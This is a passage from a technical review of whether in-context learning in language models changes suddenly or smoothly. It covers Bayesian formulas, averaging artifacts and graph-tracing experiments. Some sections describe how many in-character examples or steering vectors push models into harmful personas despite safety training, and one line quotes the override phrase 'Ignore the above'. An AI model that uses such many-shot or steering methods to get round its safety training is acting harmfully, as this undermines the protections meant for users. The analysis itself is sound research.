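A model's underlying probabilities may not change smoothly along a prompt. Loss usually falls smoothly along a text when averaged over many texts, but individual texts could have jumps at different places. The in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues compares only the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th, so it would be the same for a steady improvement and a sudden one between those points. A single token can also reverse an answer, as in the prompt where "Ignore the above" cancels forty examples. Researchers therefore have to measure whether the probabilities change smoothly on the task they are studying.

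Scoring has the same effect as prompts get longer. Suppose a prompt teaches a model a made-up cipher, and each test answer is five letters long, with one token per letter. The probability of getting each letter right rises by 0.02 with every example, from 0.2 after 10 examples to 1 after 50. Exact match, which requires all five letters to be right, is then 0.0003 after 10 examples, 0.08 after 30 and 0.33 after 40. Half of its rise happens in the last six or seven examples, although every example improves the individual letters by the same amount. A researcher who counts a persona as adopted only when five answers in a row are in character would get the same kind of curve.

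Small test sets matter less if researchers can read the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a model's chance of producing the whole right answer is exactly the product of the probabilities of the right tokens, each computed with the earlier right tokens in place, even if the errors are not independent. Researchers can then measure a probability of 0.0003 in one run, where detecting it by sampling would take thousands of answers. If a model returns only text, they still have to count successes, and a low success rate can look like zero.

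Researchers can avoid sparse sampling when they vary the number of examples in a prompt. Filling the gap between 20 and 30 examples takes only nine more prompts, whereas filling the gap between the two largest GPT-3 models would require training new models.

But measuring in more places makes it more likely that a jump will appear by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that a few combinations of task, metric and model family in BIG-Bench might show a jump by luck, because there are at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families. An experimenter who checks every token, layer and threshold runs the same risk, as the search for "cliff tokens" in math solutions showed.

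Luck in training drops out of the explanation. With fixed weights, the model that sees 24 examples is the same model that sees 25, so the two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found across training runs can't produce a jump between them. (A claim about language models in general would still need several models.)

Differences between prompts can produce a jump, just as differences between training runs can. The 25th example may be unusually clear, or the first to cover a certain kind of case, and the resulting jump would then be little evidence about context length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends varying the prompts before claiming emergence. Shuffling the examples is a way to do that here. If the jump moves with one particular example, that example's content is responsible, but if it stays at 25 whatever the order, the number of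 examples is the better explanation.

The test questions can also differ in difficulty, because each prediction that a single run makes along a prompt is for a different item. Asking the same set of questions after 10 examples, again after 11, and so on keeps the difficulty constant but takes more computation.

Even with all these precautions, a metric based on the top answer still has a threshold. Measuring after every example shows exactly where the top answer switches, but the switch looks just as abrupt. Only the log-odds show whether that example had a larger effect than the examples around it.

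## Steady evidence, sudden answers, and what averages hide

Steadily accumulating evidence can switch a model's top answer at an example that had no special effect, as in the invented reversed-label model. In their work on personas and reversed labels, Bigelow and colleagues turned this idea into a formula that predicts how many examples a model needs before it takes on a persona. The formula fits their measurements closely, but they fitted it to averages over many prompts, and an average can rise smoothly even if the model's behavior jumps on every prompt.

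### Adding up evidence

Consider two hypotheses about a prompt: its answers come from someone with a given persona (c), or they do not (c′). By Bayes' rule, seeing the examples x multiplies the odds of c by the probability of x under c divided by its probability under c′. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of c given x = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

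The first term is the prior, which Bigelow and colleagues write as b. It is negative for a persona that the model rarely shows by default. The second term is the evidence from the examples.

To model the evidence, they assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-probability for every example whose answer contradicts it. Every answer in their prompts fits the persona, so c loses nothing and c′ loses the same amount with each example. The evidence would then grow in proportion to the number of examples, N.

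Real models seem to gain less from later examples. Earlier studies of long prompts found that the loss on the n-th example, above some minimum, shrinks roughly as A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Over N examples this adds up to about A·N^(1−α)/(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues therefore replace N with N^(1−α) and combine the constants into one factor, γ. Every example counts equally if α is 0, but doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples if α is 0.5. This discount comes from measured curves, not from Bayes' rule, so the formula partly describes the behavior it is meant to explain.

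Steering enters as a third term. To build a steering vector, Bigelow and colleagues averaged a layer's activations over prompts that ended with an in-character answer and subtracted the average over prompts with the opposite answer. They then added m times this vector to the layer's activations while the model read a new prompt. If the model encodes the persona as a direction in its activations, and the log-odds rise linearly along that direction, steering adds the same amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. Mathematically, that is the same as changing the prior. The full formula is:

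log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Bigelow and colleagues also assume that the probability of an in-character answer equals the posterior probability of c. It is then the logistic function of the log-odds, the two-answer softmax that also gave the probabilities in the reversed-label example. The transition point N* is where the log-odds reach zero:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

### Where the switch comes from

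Take b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, with no steering. The log-odds are then −6 + 1.5√N.

| Examples (N) | Log-odds | Probability of the in-character answer | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3.0 | 0.05 | usual |
| 9 | −1.5 | 0.18 | usual |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | tie |
| 25 | +1.5 | 0.82 | in character |
| 36 | +3.0 | 0.95 | in character |

The top answer flips at 16 examples, but the probability of the in-character answer takes from about 6 examples to about 30 to rise from 10% to 90%. The first example adds 1.5 nats to the log-odds but raises the probability only from 0.2% to 1.1%. The 17th adds 0.18 nats, about an eighth as much, yet it puts the in-character answer ahead.

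If training has made the persona much less likely, so that b is −12, the transition point moves from 16 examples to 64. Whether the switch also becomes sharper depends on the horizontal axis.

| | b = −6 | b = −12 |
|---|---|---|
| Transition point | 16 examples | 64 examples |
| Rise from 10% to 90% | about 6 to 30 | about 43 to 90 |
| Width in examples | 23 | 47 |
| Width in √N | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Last length divided by first | 4.6 | 2.1 |

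With the stronger prior, the rise is less than half as wide on a logarithmic axis, which shows ratios, but twice as wide on a linear axis, because the later examples each count for less. Near the transition, one more example adds about 0.19 nats with the weaker prior and 0.09 with the stronger one. A strongly suppressed persona can therefore seem to emerge abruptly on a logarithmic axis even though each example adds less evidence.

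Steering moves the transition point a long way. If a is 2 in the first example, steering with m = 1 lowers N* from 16 to about 7, and m = −1 raises it to about 28. At 16 examples, going from m = −1 to m = 1 raises the probability from 12% to 88%. Bigelow and colleagues draw the combinations of N and m at which the log-odds are zero as a "phase boundary", and warn that behavior can change suddenly and dramatically when it is crossed. In their formula, though, the probability passes smoothly through 50% at the boundary.

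### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 statements, and the model had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say each one. The in-character answer was "Yes" for half of the statements. Each prompt contained up to 128 statements with in-character answers, followed by a new statement for the model to answer.

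For each of 25 context lengths and 29 steering strengths, they drew 100 random sequences of examples, recorded the probability of the in-character answer and averaged the 100 results. They then fitted the formula's four constants to the 725 averages for each persona and model. To test the formula, they left out about three neighboring steering strengths at a time, fitted it to the rest, and compared its predictions for the missing strengths with the measured averages.

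| Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for transition points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The correlation for probabilities was also 0.98 with the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which started to match the personas after only a few examples. It was 0.96 for financial news with reversed labels and 0.87 for harmless traits that the models show readily anyway.

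These results are impressive for a fit with four constants. They are good evidence that the effects of examples and steering add up in the log-odds, but weaker evidence about the effect of context length. Bigelow and colleagues held out steering strengths rather than context lengths, so each fit used whole curves, from 0 to 128 examples, at similar strengths. The test does not show whether data from the first 20 examples are enough to predict what happens after 100.

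The correlation is also a poor measure of sharpness, because most of the measurements lie on the flat parts of the curve, where a gradual rise and a sudden jump look alike. Across the 25 context lengths in the experiment, the smooth curve with b = −6 has a correlation of 0.94 with a step from 0 to 1 at 16 examples. A correlation of 0.98 is only slightly higher, even though the two explanations are very different.

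The formula also fails when the steering is too strong. For Llama-3.1-8B, it holds for strengths between about −3 and 3 on the three darker personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the nihilistic ones. Beyond some strength, the average probability of an in-character answer drifts to 0.5, even in long prompts. Bigelow and colleagues call this chance level, but a model that answered "Yes" to everything would also average 0.5, because "Yes" is in character for exactly half of the statements.

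### Other formulas that fit

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, started from the same rule and derived a different curve. With two tasks, their formula for the probability of the next example after n examples is:

p = (P₊^(Kn+1)·ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1)·ρ₋) / (P₊^(Kn)·ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn)·ρ₋)

Here ρ₊ is the prior probability of the task the examples come from, and ρ₋ is that of the alternative. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of a single example under each task. K measures how much the model learns from each example, which can be more or less than a full Bayesian update. The log-odds of the right task are log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + Kn·log(P₊/P₋), a straight line in n. The 100th example therefore counts as much as the first, unlike in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues.

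The two formulas can have the same prior and transition point but different transition widths. With prior log-odds of −6 and a transition at 16 examples, each example must add 0.375 nats if all examples add the same amount of evidence. The posterior then rises from 10% to 90% between about 10 and 22 examples, compared with 6 and 30 under the other formula. Careful measurements around the transition could distinguish the two formulas, although the probability p of the next example levels off at P₊, which may be well below 1.

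In practice, the Bayesian formula has not fit clearly better than the alternatives. Arora and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 to 405 billion weights, on reasoning questions, persona questions and harmful requests. They compared their formula with two power laws and a logistic function of the logarithm of n, none of which assumes any prior or competing hypotheses. The average error, as a fraction of the mean probability, was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.160 for the logistic one, and 0.164 and 0.168 for the power laws. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. They say explicitly that they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because other formulas fit equally well.

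The Bayesian formula did better at prediction in small transformers trained on artificial text. When each formula was fitted to only the first 5% of a curve, the Bayesian formula's error on the rest was 0.049, against 0.062 for the best of the others. This is a harder test than fitting the whole curve, and the persona experiments don't include one like it.

If the formula is roughly right, its constants help explain why safety training doesn't remove an unwanted behavior. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior, but with enough examples the posterior still approached 1. In terms of the worked example, b went from −6 toward −12, which delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. In the small transformers, a method that trains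 on pairs of preferred and rejected texts changed not only the prior but also the probabilities the model gave to examples within each task.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, reviews more than a century of learning curves, from telegraph operators to neural networks, and shows that different mechanisms can produce the same shape. He concludes that we can infer little about a learner's internal structure from the shape of its curve. He also notes that pass-or-fail scoring can turn a steadily slowing curve into an S-shaped one. A good fit to an S-shaped curve is therefore consistent with evidence accumulating gradually inside the model, but doesn't show that this happens.

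### Averaging hypotheses or picking one

So far the probability of an answer has followed the posterior. A model might instead act on whichever hypothesis is currently the most probable and ignore the rest. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, used this distinction to explain sharp changes in GPT-3.5.

Suppose a prompt lists coin flips that strictly alternate between heads and tails. They could come from a fair coin or from a rule that always alternates. In model averaging, the prediction is a weighted mean of what the hypotheses predict, with their posterior probabilities as weights:

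p(y|x) = Σ_h p(y|h)·p(h|x)

In model selection, only the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability counts:

p(y|x) = p(y|h*), where h* is the h that maximizes p(h|x)

Each alternating flip has a probability of one under the rule and one half under the fair coin, so it doubles the odds of the rule, adding 0.69 nats to the log odds. The table uses made-up prior odds of 1 to 1,024 for the rule.

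| Flips seen | Posterior of the rule | Next flip alternates (averaging) | Next flip alternates (selection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1 |

The evidence is the same in both cases. Only selection produces a real step, at 10 flips, where the two hypotheses are equally probable.

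In a 2023 experiment, Bigelow and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 repeating patterns of heads and tails and asked whether a random process had produced them. The model gave "random" a high probability for short sequences, but that probability quickly fell to almost zero at a length that differed between patterns. In a control with 20 sequences of truly random flips, it stayed at about 0.6 on average, so length alone did not cause the drop. The researchers also had a related model continue the sequences, and measured the total probability of continuations that kept to the pattern for six flips. That total rose sharply. They took the results as evidence for selection over averaging.

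The second measure has the same weakness as exact match, since a continuation counts only if all six flips fit. The question about randomness avoids that problem because its answer is a single word, but averaging would still make that answer change quickly. If the model's probability of "random" equals the posterior, it falls from 90% to 10% in about six flips, since each flip adds 0.69 nats of evidence. That drop looks almost vertical on a graph that runs from 0 to 100 flips. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledged that the measured curves were steep but smooth. To describe these curves, they proposed a compromise that raises each posterior probability to a power τ and rescales the results to sum to one. This is averaging when τ = 1, and it approaches selection as τ grows.

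With two hypotheses, raising the posteriors to the power τ multiplies the log-odds by τ. In the persona formula, a curve with b = −12 and γ = 3 could therefore come from pure averaging with those constants, or from partial selection with τ = 2, b = −6 and γ = 1.5. Both produce the same curve, and researchers estimate b and γ from that curve, so the fit cannot distinguish the two explanations. The later work on personas uses the averaging interpretation, so partly overlapping groups of researchers have explained S-shaped curves in both ways.

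To separate the explanations, a researcher needs to know the right prior and the right amount of evidence in advance. Theory gives some reason to expect averaging. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) shows mathematically that a model performs it implicitly if the text it learned from has a certain statistical structure, with a hidden concept behind each set of examples. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, tested it by training small transformers on artificial data for which they could calculate the exact posterior. (They use "model selection" for working out which class of function produced the data, and their benchmark weights the classes by probability, so in the terms used here it is averaging.)

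In one test, the function behind a prompt either swapped symbols in pairs or moved them around in groups of three. The predictions of a transformer with 2.8 million weights implied a posterior that was, on average, within 0.001 of the exact one. A rule that always picked the more probable class would not match so closely where the evidence was mixed. Large general-purpose models followed the Bayesian pattern only roughly, with errors about 55 times as large. That figure is approximate because Dalal and colleagues could see only the top few token probabilities or small samples of these models' answers.

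Their calculations also show that averaging over hypotheses can produce abrupt changes. Suppose a prompt gives examples of a function that maps the numbers 0 to 15 onto each other. The function either adds the same amount to every number, wrapping around at 16, or is an arbitrary one-to-one mapping, with equal prior probability. After one example, the posterior of the simple rule is still 0.5. After a second example that fits the rule, it rises to 0.94, because an arbitrary mapping would have had only a 1 in 15 chance of fitting. After a third, it is 0.995. An ideal reasoner that never discards a hypothesis would therefore go from undecided to nearly certain after a single example.

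### What an average over prompts can hide

Each point that Bigelow and colleagues fitted in the persona curves is a mean over 100 prompts with different examples and a different final question. This averaging is a further problem with the curves, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on how a model combines hypotheses.

In the worked example, the average probability at 16 examples is 0.5. Every prompt might give a probability of about 0.5, or half of the prompts might still be at 0 and the other half already at 1. In the second case, each prompt might jump from 0 to 1 at its own length. If 5 of 100 prompts have jumped by 4 examples, 18 by 9, 50 by 16, 82 by 25 and 95 by 36, the averages are exactly those in the table.

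The difference matters to users. If every prompt is at 0.5 after 16 examples, anyone who asks the same question several times will see a mix of usual and in-character answers. If half the prompts have jumped, some users will get the persona every time and others never will.

Nor do the held-out predictions help. Give each prompt its own random offset, a fixed amount added to its log-odds, and let its answer jump from 0 to 1 as soon as the total passes zero. If the offsets follow a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly heavier tails, the share of prompts that have jumped is

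1 / (1 + e^(−(b + γN^(1−α) + a·m)))

This is the original formula for every context length and steering strength, with the same predicted transition points. But the constants b and γ now describe how the jumps are spread across prompts rather than how quickly any one prompt changes.

The truth may well lie between the two extremes. Suppose each prompt follows a smooth curve with log-odds of −12 + 3√N plus its own offset, and the offsets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.8 nats. A typical prompt then goes from 10% to 90% between about 11 and 22 examples. The average over many prompts looks much like −6 + 1.5√N, which makes the same rise between about 6 and 30 examples. Differences between prompts make the average rise more gradually than the individual curves, so the fitted width probably overstates how gradual the change is for a single prompt.

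Bigelow and colleagues say they fit averages to describe behavior across a population of prompts, and they report that the formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data. They compare this with findings that groups of people can behave optimally even when individuals do not. But the poorer fit to raw data could come from smooth curves with different offsets, jumps at different lengths, or some questions being harder than others.

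The 2023 coin-flip study comes closer to what is needed, because many of its curves follow one repeating sequence as it gets longer, without averaging. Those curves were steep but not vertical. In the same paper, Bigelow and colleagues suggested that sudden changes might be common in in-context learning, and that other researchers had missed them by averaging over many prompts. Their evidence is limited because repeating coin flips are a much simpler context than a conversation, and the main model they studied is no longer available. They did find similar results for the question about randomness with an open model of 70 billion weights.

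### Smooth averages built from other curves

Several studies have compared an averaged curve with the individual curves behind it. They plot results against attempts, training or working time instead of context length, so they cannot show what happens as a prompt grows. But they show that the shape of an average can be misleading.

In Novikov's basic model of learning, a learner meets situations at random and masters each one completely the first time it comes up. With 20 equally common situations, the average chance of being ready for the next one is 64% after 20 trials and 95% after 60. This average follows a smooth exponential curve even though each situation is learned in a single step.

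An average can also have a different mathematical form from its parts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied models that try a math problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. They confirmed this pattern on individual problems, using Pythia models and 128 competition problems. But when they averaged over the problems, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell as a power law, which is much slower. This happens because a small group of very hard problems dominates the average once the models have solved the others. For example, a problem with p = 0.5 has a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts. If p is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average chance of remaining unsolved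 is 10%.

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, found more abrupt changes beneath a gradual average. They tested small Pythia models throughout training to see whether the models preferred the right verb in sentences such as "The athlete near the bikes is". Average accuracy changed little at first and then improved, slowly in the smallest models. When Michaelov and Arnett separated the sentences by type, they found that the models at first nearly always preferred "is" to "are". Then, between about 128 and 512 training steps, accuracy rose sharply on sentences with a plural subject and no misleading noun, and fell sharply on sentences like the one above, where a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb. The models seem to have started matching the verb to the nearest noun. These gains and losses partly canceled out in the average.

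Michaelov and Arnett call such changes "hidden breakthroughs", but they measured accuracy, so some of the sharpness could come from the scoring. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, avoid this problem by using the loss on single tokens, which has no threshold. They tracked the same tokens, each in its own passage of text, through more than a hundred training runs of models with up to 6 billion weights. The loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped fairly quickly and then leveled off. The timing of the drop varied between tokens, but for a given token it was about the same across runs with different random seeds. The loss dropped early for many tokens and later for progressively fewer, and this spread in timing was enough to reproduce the smooth power law of the average loss. The same held when they plotted the loss against the amount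 of training data or the size of the model.

This is the best evidence that a smooth curve can consist mostly of localized changes, but the drops were not instantaneous. Wang and colleagues describe them with S-shaped curves, a shape they say they chose for simplicity rather than exactness.

Averaging can even create a regular curve that seems to call for a single explanation. *EdgeBench* (2026) measured how AI agents improved over 12 hours of work on each of 134 tasks. The average over all the tasks closely followed a logistic function of the logarithm of time, and the fit improved as more tasks were included, but progress on individual tasks was noisy and irregular and did not follow that curve. The average has nearly the same shape as the persona curves, which are logistic in N^(1−α).

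For personas, the missing evidence should be easy to obtain. Bigelow and colleagues recorded a probability for each of the 100 prompts at every context length before averaging the probabilities, so they could check whether the log-odds at the transition point form two clusters.

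## The graph-tracing experiments

The persona curves record only the probabilities of answers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), also tracked a model's activations as its prompt grew. They reported a "sudden re-organization" of those activations. Their work is the main evidence that a long prompt can rearrange a model's internal representations and not just change its answers.

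### Words on a grid

Park and colleagues placed 16 everyday words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They linked each word to the ones beside, above and below it, which makes the grid a graph, a network of nodes joined by links. A random walk then moved from word to word along the links, and the prompt listed the words in the order of the walk. The prompt never mentioned a grid. To predict the next word well, the model, Llama-3.1-8B, had to pick up from the list which words can follow which. Other prompts used a hexagonal lattice of 30 words or a ring of 10. (For the ring, the prompt listed randomly chosen pairs of neighbors instead of a walk.)

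To see how the model represented the words, the researchers averaged each word's residual-stream activations at one layer over the latest 50 tokens. They then ran a principal component analysis on the averages. This finds the direction along which the averages vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the averages along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional map of the words.

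With 1,400 tokens of context, the map for layer 26 looked like the grid, although the words at the edges were bunched together. When the graph was a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in the map for layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides in the map for layer 26, as they were on the ring. The maps for a smaller Llama model and two Gemma models also resembled the graphs.

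### Energy and accuracy

Maps are hard to compare across many context lengths, so Park and colleagues also computed the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ_{i,j} A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbors in the graph and 0 otherwise. Suppose four words lie at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. If the graph links them in that order, there are three links of length 1, and the energy is 6 because the sum counts each link twice. If the graph instead links the words at 0 and 3, 3 and 1, and 1 and 2, the energy is 28.

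Their accuracy score is the total probability the model gives to valid next words. If "car" has the neighbors "apple" and "bird", the score after "car" is the probability of "apple" plus the probability of "bird".

As the context grew, the energy fell and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb rapidly. The order was the same in all five models they tested and on all three graphs. Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure of the graph before it can make valid predictions. (Whether the predictions depend on this geometry is the subject of the next section.)

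The early fall in energy may come partly from noise, because each word's vector is an average, and averages of only a few activations are noisy. The researchers ran as many prompts as there were words, each starting at a different word, so after l tokens they had about l activations per word, up to the limit of 50. If a word's activations scatter independently around a fixed point with variance s², the noise adds about 2s²/l to the squared distance between two averages. This addition shrinks fivefold between 10 and 50 tokens even if the fixed points stay the same. On the 16-word grid, accuracy starts to climb after about 26 examples, when each average still includes fewer than 50 activations, so some of the drop in energy before that point could come from the averaging.

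### Two phases and a comparison with copying

Accuracy would also rise if the model only repeated neighbors that it had already seen in the prompt. Park and colleagues worked out how fast this would happen under two simple assumptions. In one-shot memorization, the model scores 1 if the current word has occurred before and 0 otherwise. If the prompt draws its words at random from a set of n, the expected score after l draws is

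p₁ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

In two-shot memorization, the word must have occurred at least twice:

p₂ = p₁ − l · (1/n) · ((n − 1)/n)^(l−1)

With 50 words, the two scores after 50 draws are 64% and 26%.

Neither curve matched Llama's accuracy on a ring of 50 words or a grid of 25. The measured accuracy improved very slowly at first and then much faster. Park and colleagues fitted one straight line to each phase and called the point where the lines meet the transition point. The transition point came after 12.86 examples on the 10-word ring and 25.58 on the 16-word grid.

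The mismatch rules out a model that copies perfectly from the first or second sighting, but not one that copies with growing confidence. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, which repeated the word-grid task, treats such baselines as showing when copying becomes possible, not as upper bounds on performance. The formulas also assume independent draws, whereas a random walk often doubles back. On a 25-word grid, the third word of a walk matches the first 31% of the time, but the one-shot formula gives only an 8% chance that a word has already occurred after two draws.

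On hexagonal lattices of 48 to 286 words, Llama's accuracy was generally below both curves. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may use a different process on these lattices, but imperfect copying would also result in low accuracy.

On larger graphs the transition came later, at a context length that grew as a power of the number of words. This held for both grids and hexagonal lattices. But simple copying also predicts a power law. For large n, p₁ is close to 1 − e^(−l/n), which depends only on the ratio of l to n, so it reaches any given level at a context length proportional to n. That is a power law with an exponent of 1. A power law alone therefore can't distinguish copying from something more interesting, though an exponent clearly different from 1 would count against this simple version of copying.

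### Percolation

Park and colleagues suggest an analogy with bond percolation to explain the bend in the accuracy curve. In bond percolation, links are added at random between separate nodes, which at first form many small clusters. On a very large square grid, a single cluster starts to take up a sizable share of the nodes once about half of the possible links are in place. That share grows from zero without a jump, but its slope changes abruptly, like that of the accuracy curve.

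They connect this to their maps through a theorem. If a model arranges the words to minimize the Dirichlet energy while keeping them spread out by a certain amount in several directions, the first two principal components give a standard drawing of the graph, called its spectral embedding. The measured components matched this drawing closely on the grid and the ring, with cosine similarities between 0.93 and 0.95, and less well on the hexagonal lattice, at about 0.75. If the graph is still in separate pieces, the lowest-energy arrangement puts all the words in a piece at the same point, so it shows only which piece each word belongs to. On this hypothesis, a recognizable map should appear when the pieces join.

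Park and colleagues call the analogy "still loose". Their graphs were small, which blurs any transition. They say a proper test would need graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100, but their grids ranged only from 16 to 361 words. They report where the transition falls at each size but not whether it narrows as the graphs grow, which finite-size scaling would check.

There is a more basic difficulty. A random walk can only move along links, so the links it has used always form one connected piece. On the grid there are no separate clusters to join. (The analogy could still apply to the links the model has registered, if it misses some of them the first time.)

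The ring prompts do produce separate pieces, because they list random pairs. But a ring is in pieces whenever two or more links are missing, so a large ring becomes connected only when almost every link is present. On the 10-word ring, a typical prompt has covered only seven or eight of the ten links by the fitted transition point, even if each example is a whole pair. The ring is then still in two or three pieces, but accuracy has already started to rise faster.

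### How sudden is the change?

The graph-tracing experiments measure summed probability, which has no threshold and increases with every small improvement. The simplest objection to claims of sudden abilities, that all-or-nothing scoring created the jump, therefore doesn't apply. The softmax can still produce a slow phase followed by a fast one, as in the reversed-label example.

The score also mixes two kinds of learning. A model that has learned only which 16 words occur in the prompt, and picks among them at random, will choose a valid neighbor about 20% of the time on the four-by-four grid. Accuracy can therefore rise from near zero to 20% before the model has learned any of the links.

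Comparing neighbors with the other words in the graph avoids this problem. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 2 27B and a 36-word grid in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They tested the model on short walks that had not appeared in the prompt and compared the logits of valid and invalid next words. The gap widened steadily over five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens. The model's path through activation space, from one word of the walk to the next, also became straighter. These results fit a gradual change, but the five lengths are so widely spaced that a bend in the curve between them could easily go unnoticed.

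Park and colleagues fitted the two phases on a logarithmic context axis, which can make a curve seem to speed up. Their one-shot baseline is an example, and the table gives its values for 25 words.

| Words seen | One-shot score | Rise since the previous row | Rise per added word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.019 |
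| 100 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.004 |

The rows are about equally far apart on a logarithmic axis, so the curve starts slowly and then steepens until about 30 words. On a linear axis, it rises fastest at the beginning and then slows down. Fitting two straight lines to the logarithmic version would produce a transition point even though the process has none. Llama's accuracy follows a different curve, which might still bend on a linear axis, but the published fits don't show whether it does.

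The paper's wording is also inconsistent. The abstract describes a "sudden" reorganization, and captions in the appendix mention an "abrupt, discontinuous change" in performance, but the caption of the main figure on energy and accuracy says the model "continuously develops" its representation. Two lines that meet at a point form a kink, which is a weaker finding than a jump, and this kink is in accuracy, not the activations.

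The evidence about the activations is their energy, and raw energy depends on their overall scale. Doubling every activation quadruples the energy without changing how the words are arranged. The figures plot a "normalized" energy, but the main text gives only the raw formula. If the normalization divides by the overall size of the vectors, the energy would fall as a component shared by all the words grew, even if neighbors got no closer together relative to other words.

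Park and colleagues repeated the analysis after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which removes any shared component. They describe the results as similar but noisier. However, for Llama-3.1-8B on the ring, the energies range from about 0.02 to 0.10 in the main figure, while the standardized energies range only from about 0.205 to 0.235, a drop of around an eighth at most. Neighbors may still have moved closer together, but by much less than the main figure suggests.

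### A map can have a threshold

The two-component maps can also make a steady change look sudden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary meanings of the words spread their vectors with a variance of 4 along each of two directions. The graph spreads them along two other directions, where the variance starts at zero and grows by 0.01 with every token.

| Tokens | Variance from word meanings | Variance from the graph | What the first two components show |
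|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1.0 | word meanings |
| 300 | 4 | 3.0 | word meanings |
| 390 | 4 | 3.9 | word meanings |
| 410 | 4 | 4.1 | the graph |
| 500 | 4 | 5.0 | the graph |

The map changes completely at token 400, when the graph's variance exceeds that of the word meanings, even though the 400th token added exactly as much graph structure as the first. Like argmax, keeping only the two largest components shows which structures have the most variance, but not how large their lead is.

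Park and colleagues also tested the days of the week, putting them on a ring in a shuffled order and listing pairs of neighbors, as before. In layer 21, the first two components still showed the days in their usual order, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the shuffled ring. Anyone who had plotted only the first two components would have concluded that the prompt had not changed the representation. For the smallest Llama model, the ordinary word ring also appeared in the second and third components instead of the first two.

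Energy computed over all dimensions does not have this cutoff. Researchers can also compute it for chosen components, and in the weekday experiment the energy fell in the third and fourth, where the new ring was. They can also avoid the problem by fixing the graph's directions in advance and measuring the variance along them at every context length. In the illustration, this would give a straight line.

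### A theory of gradual smoothing

In *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Yang, Tanaka and Hu offer a mathematical explanation of how the maps form. They argue that falling energy is a consequence of the process, not its cause. Yang and Tanaka also worked on the original experiments.

The theory assumes that each layer's attention is a mixture of four patterns, but it doesn't explain how attention comes to pick out the right words. A position can attend to earlier occurrences of the same word, that word's neighbors in the graph, all words, or the first token of the prompt. Within the first three patterns, attention divides among the eligible words roughly in proportion to how often they have occurred. The theory also assumes that the prompt begins by listing every word once and that the processing between attention layers doesn't distort the vectors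 too much.

The first result concerns a single layer. As the context grows, the activation for a word depends less on its position and approaches a fixed vector for that word:

‖h_k − z_x‖ ≤ γ/√k

Here h_k is the activation at position k, z_x is the fixed vector for word x, and γ is a constant apart from logarithmic factors. The square root comes from the random walk, in which each word's share of visits settles at a rate of about 1/√k, as the share of heads does in a long series of coin flips. Ignoring the logarithmic factors, the bound at position 400 is half the bound at position 100.

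The second result is that, apart from terms that are the same for every word, each layer replaces a word's fixed vector with a mixture of that vector and a weighted average of its neighbors' vectors. Repeated averaging removes patterns that differ sharply between neighbors and preserves those that vary smoothly across the graph.

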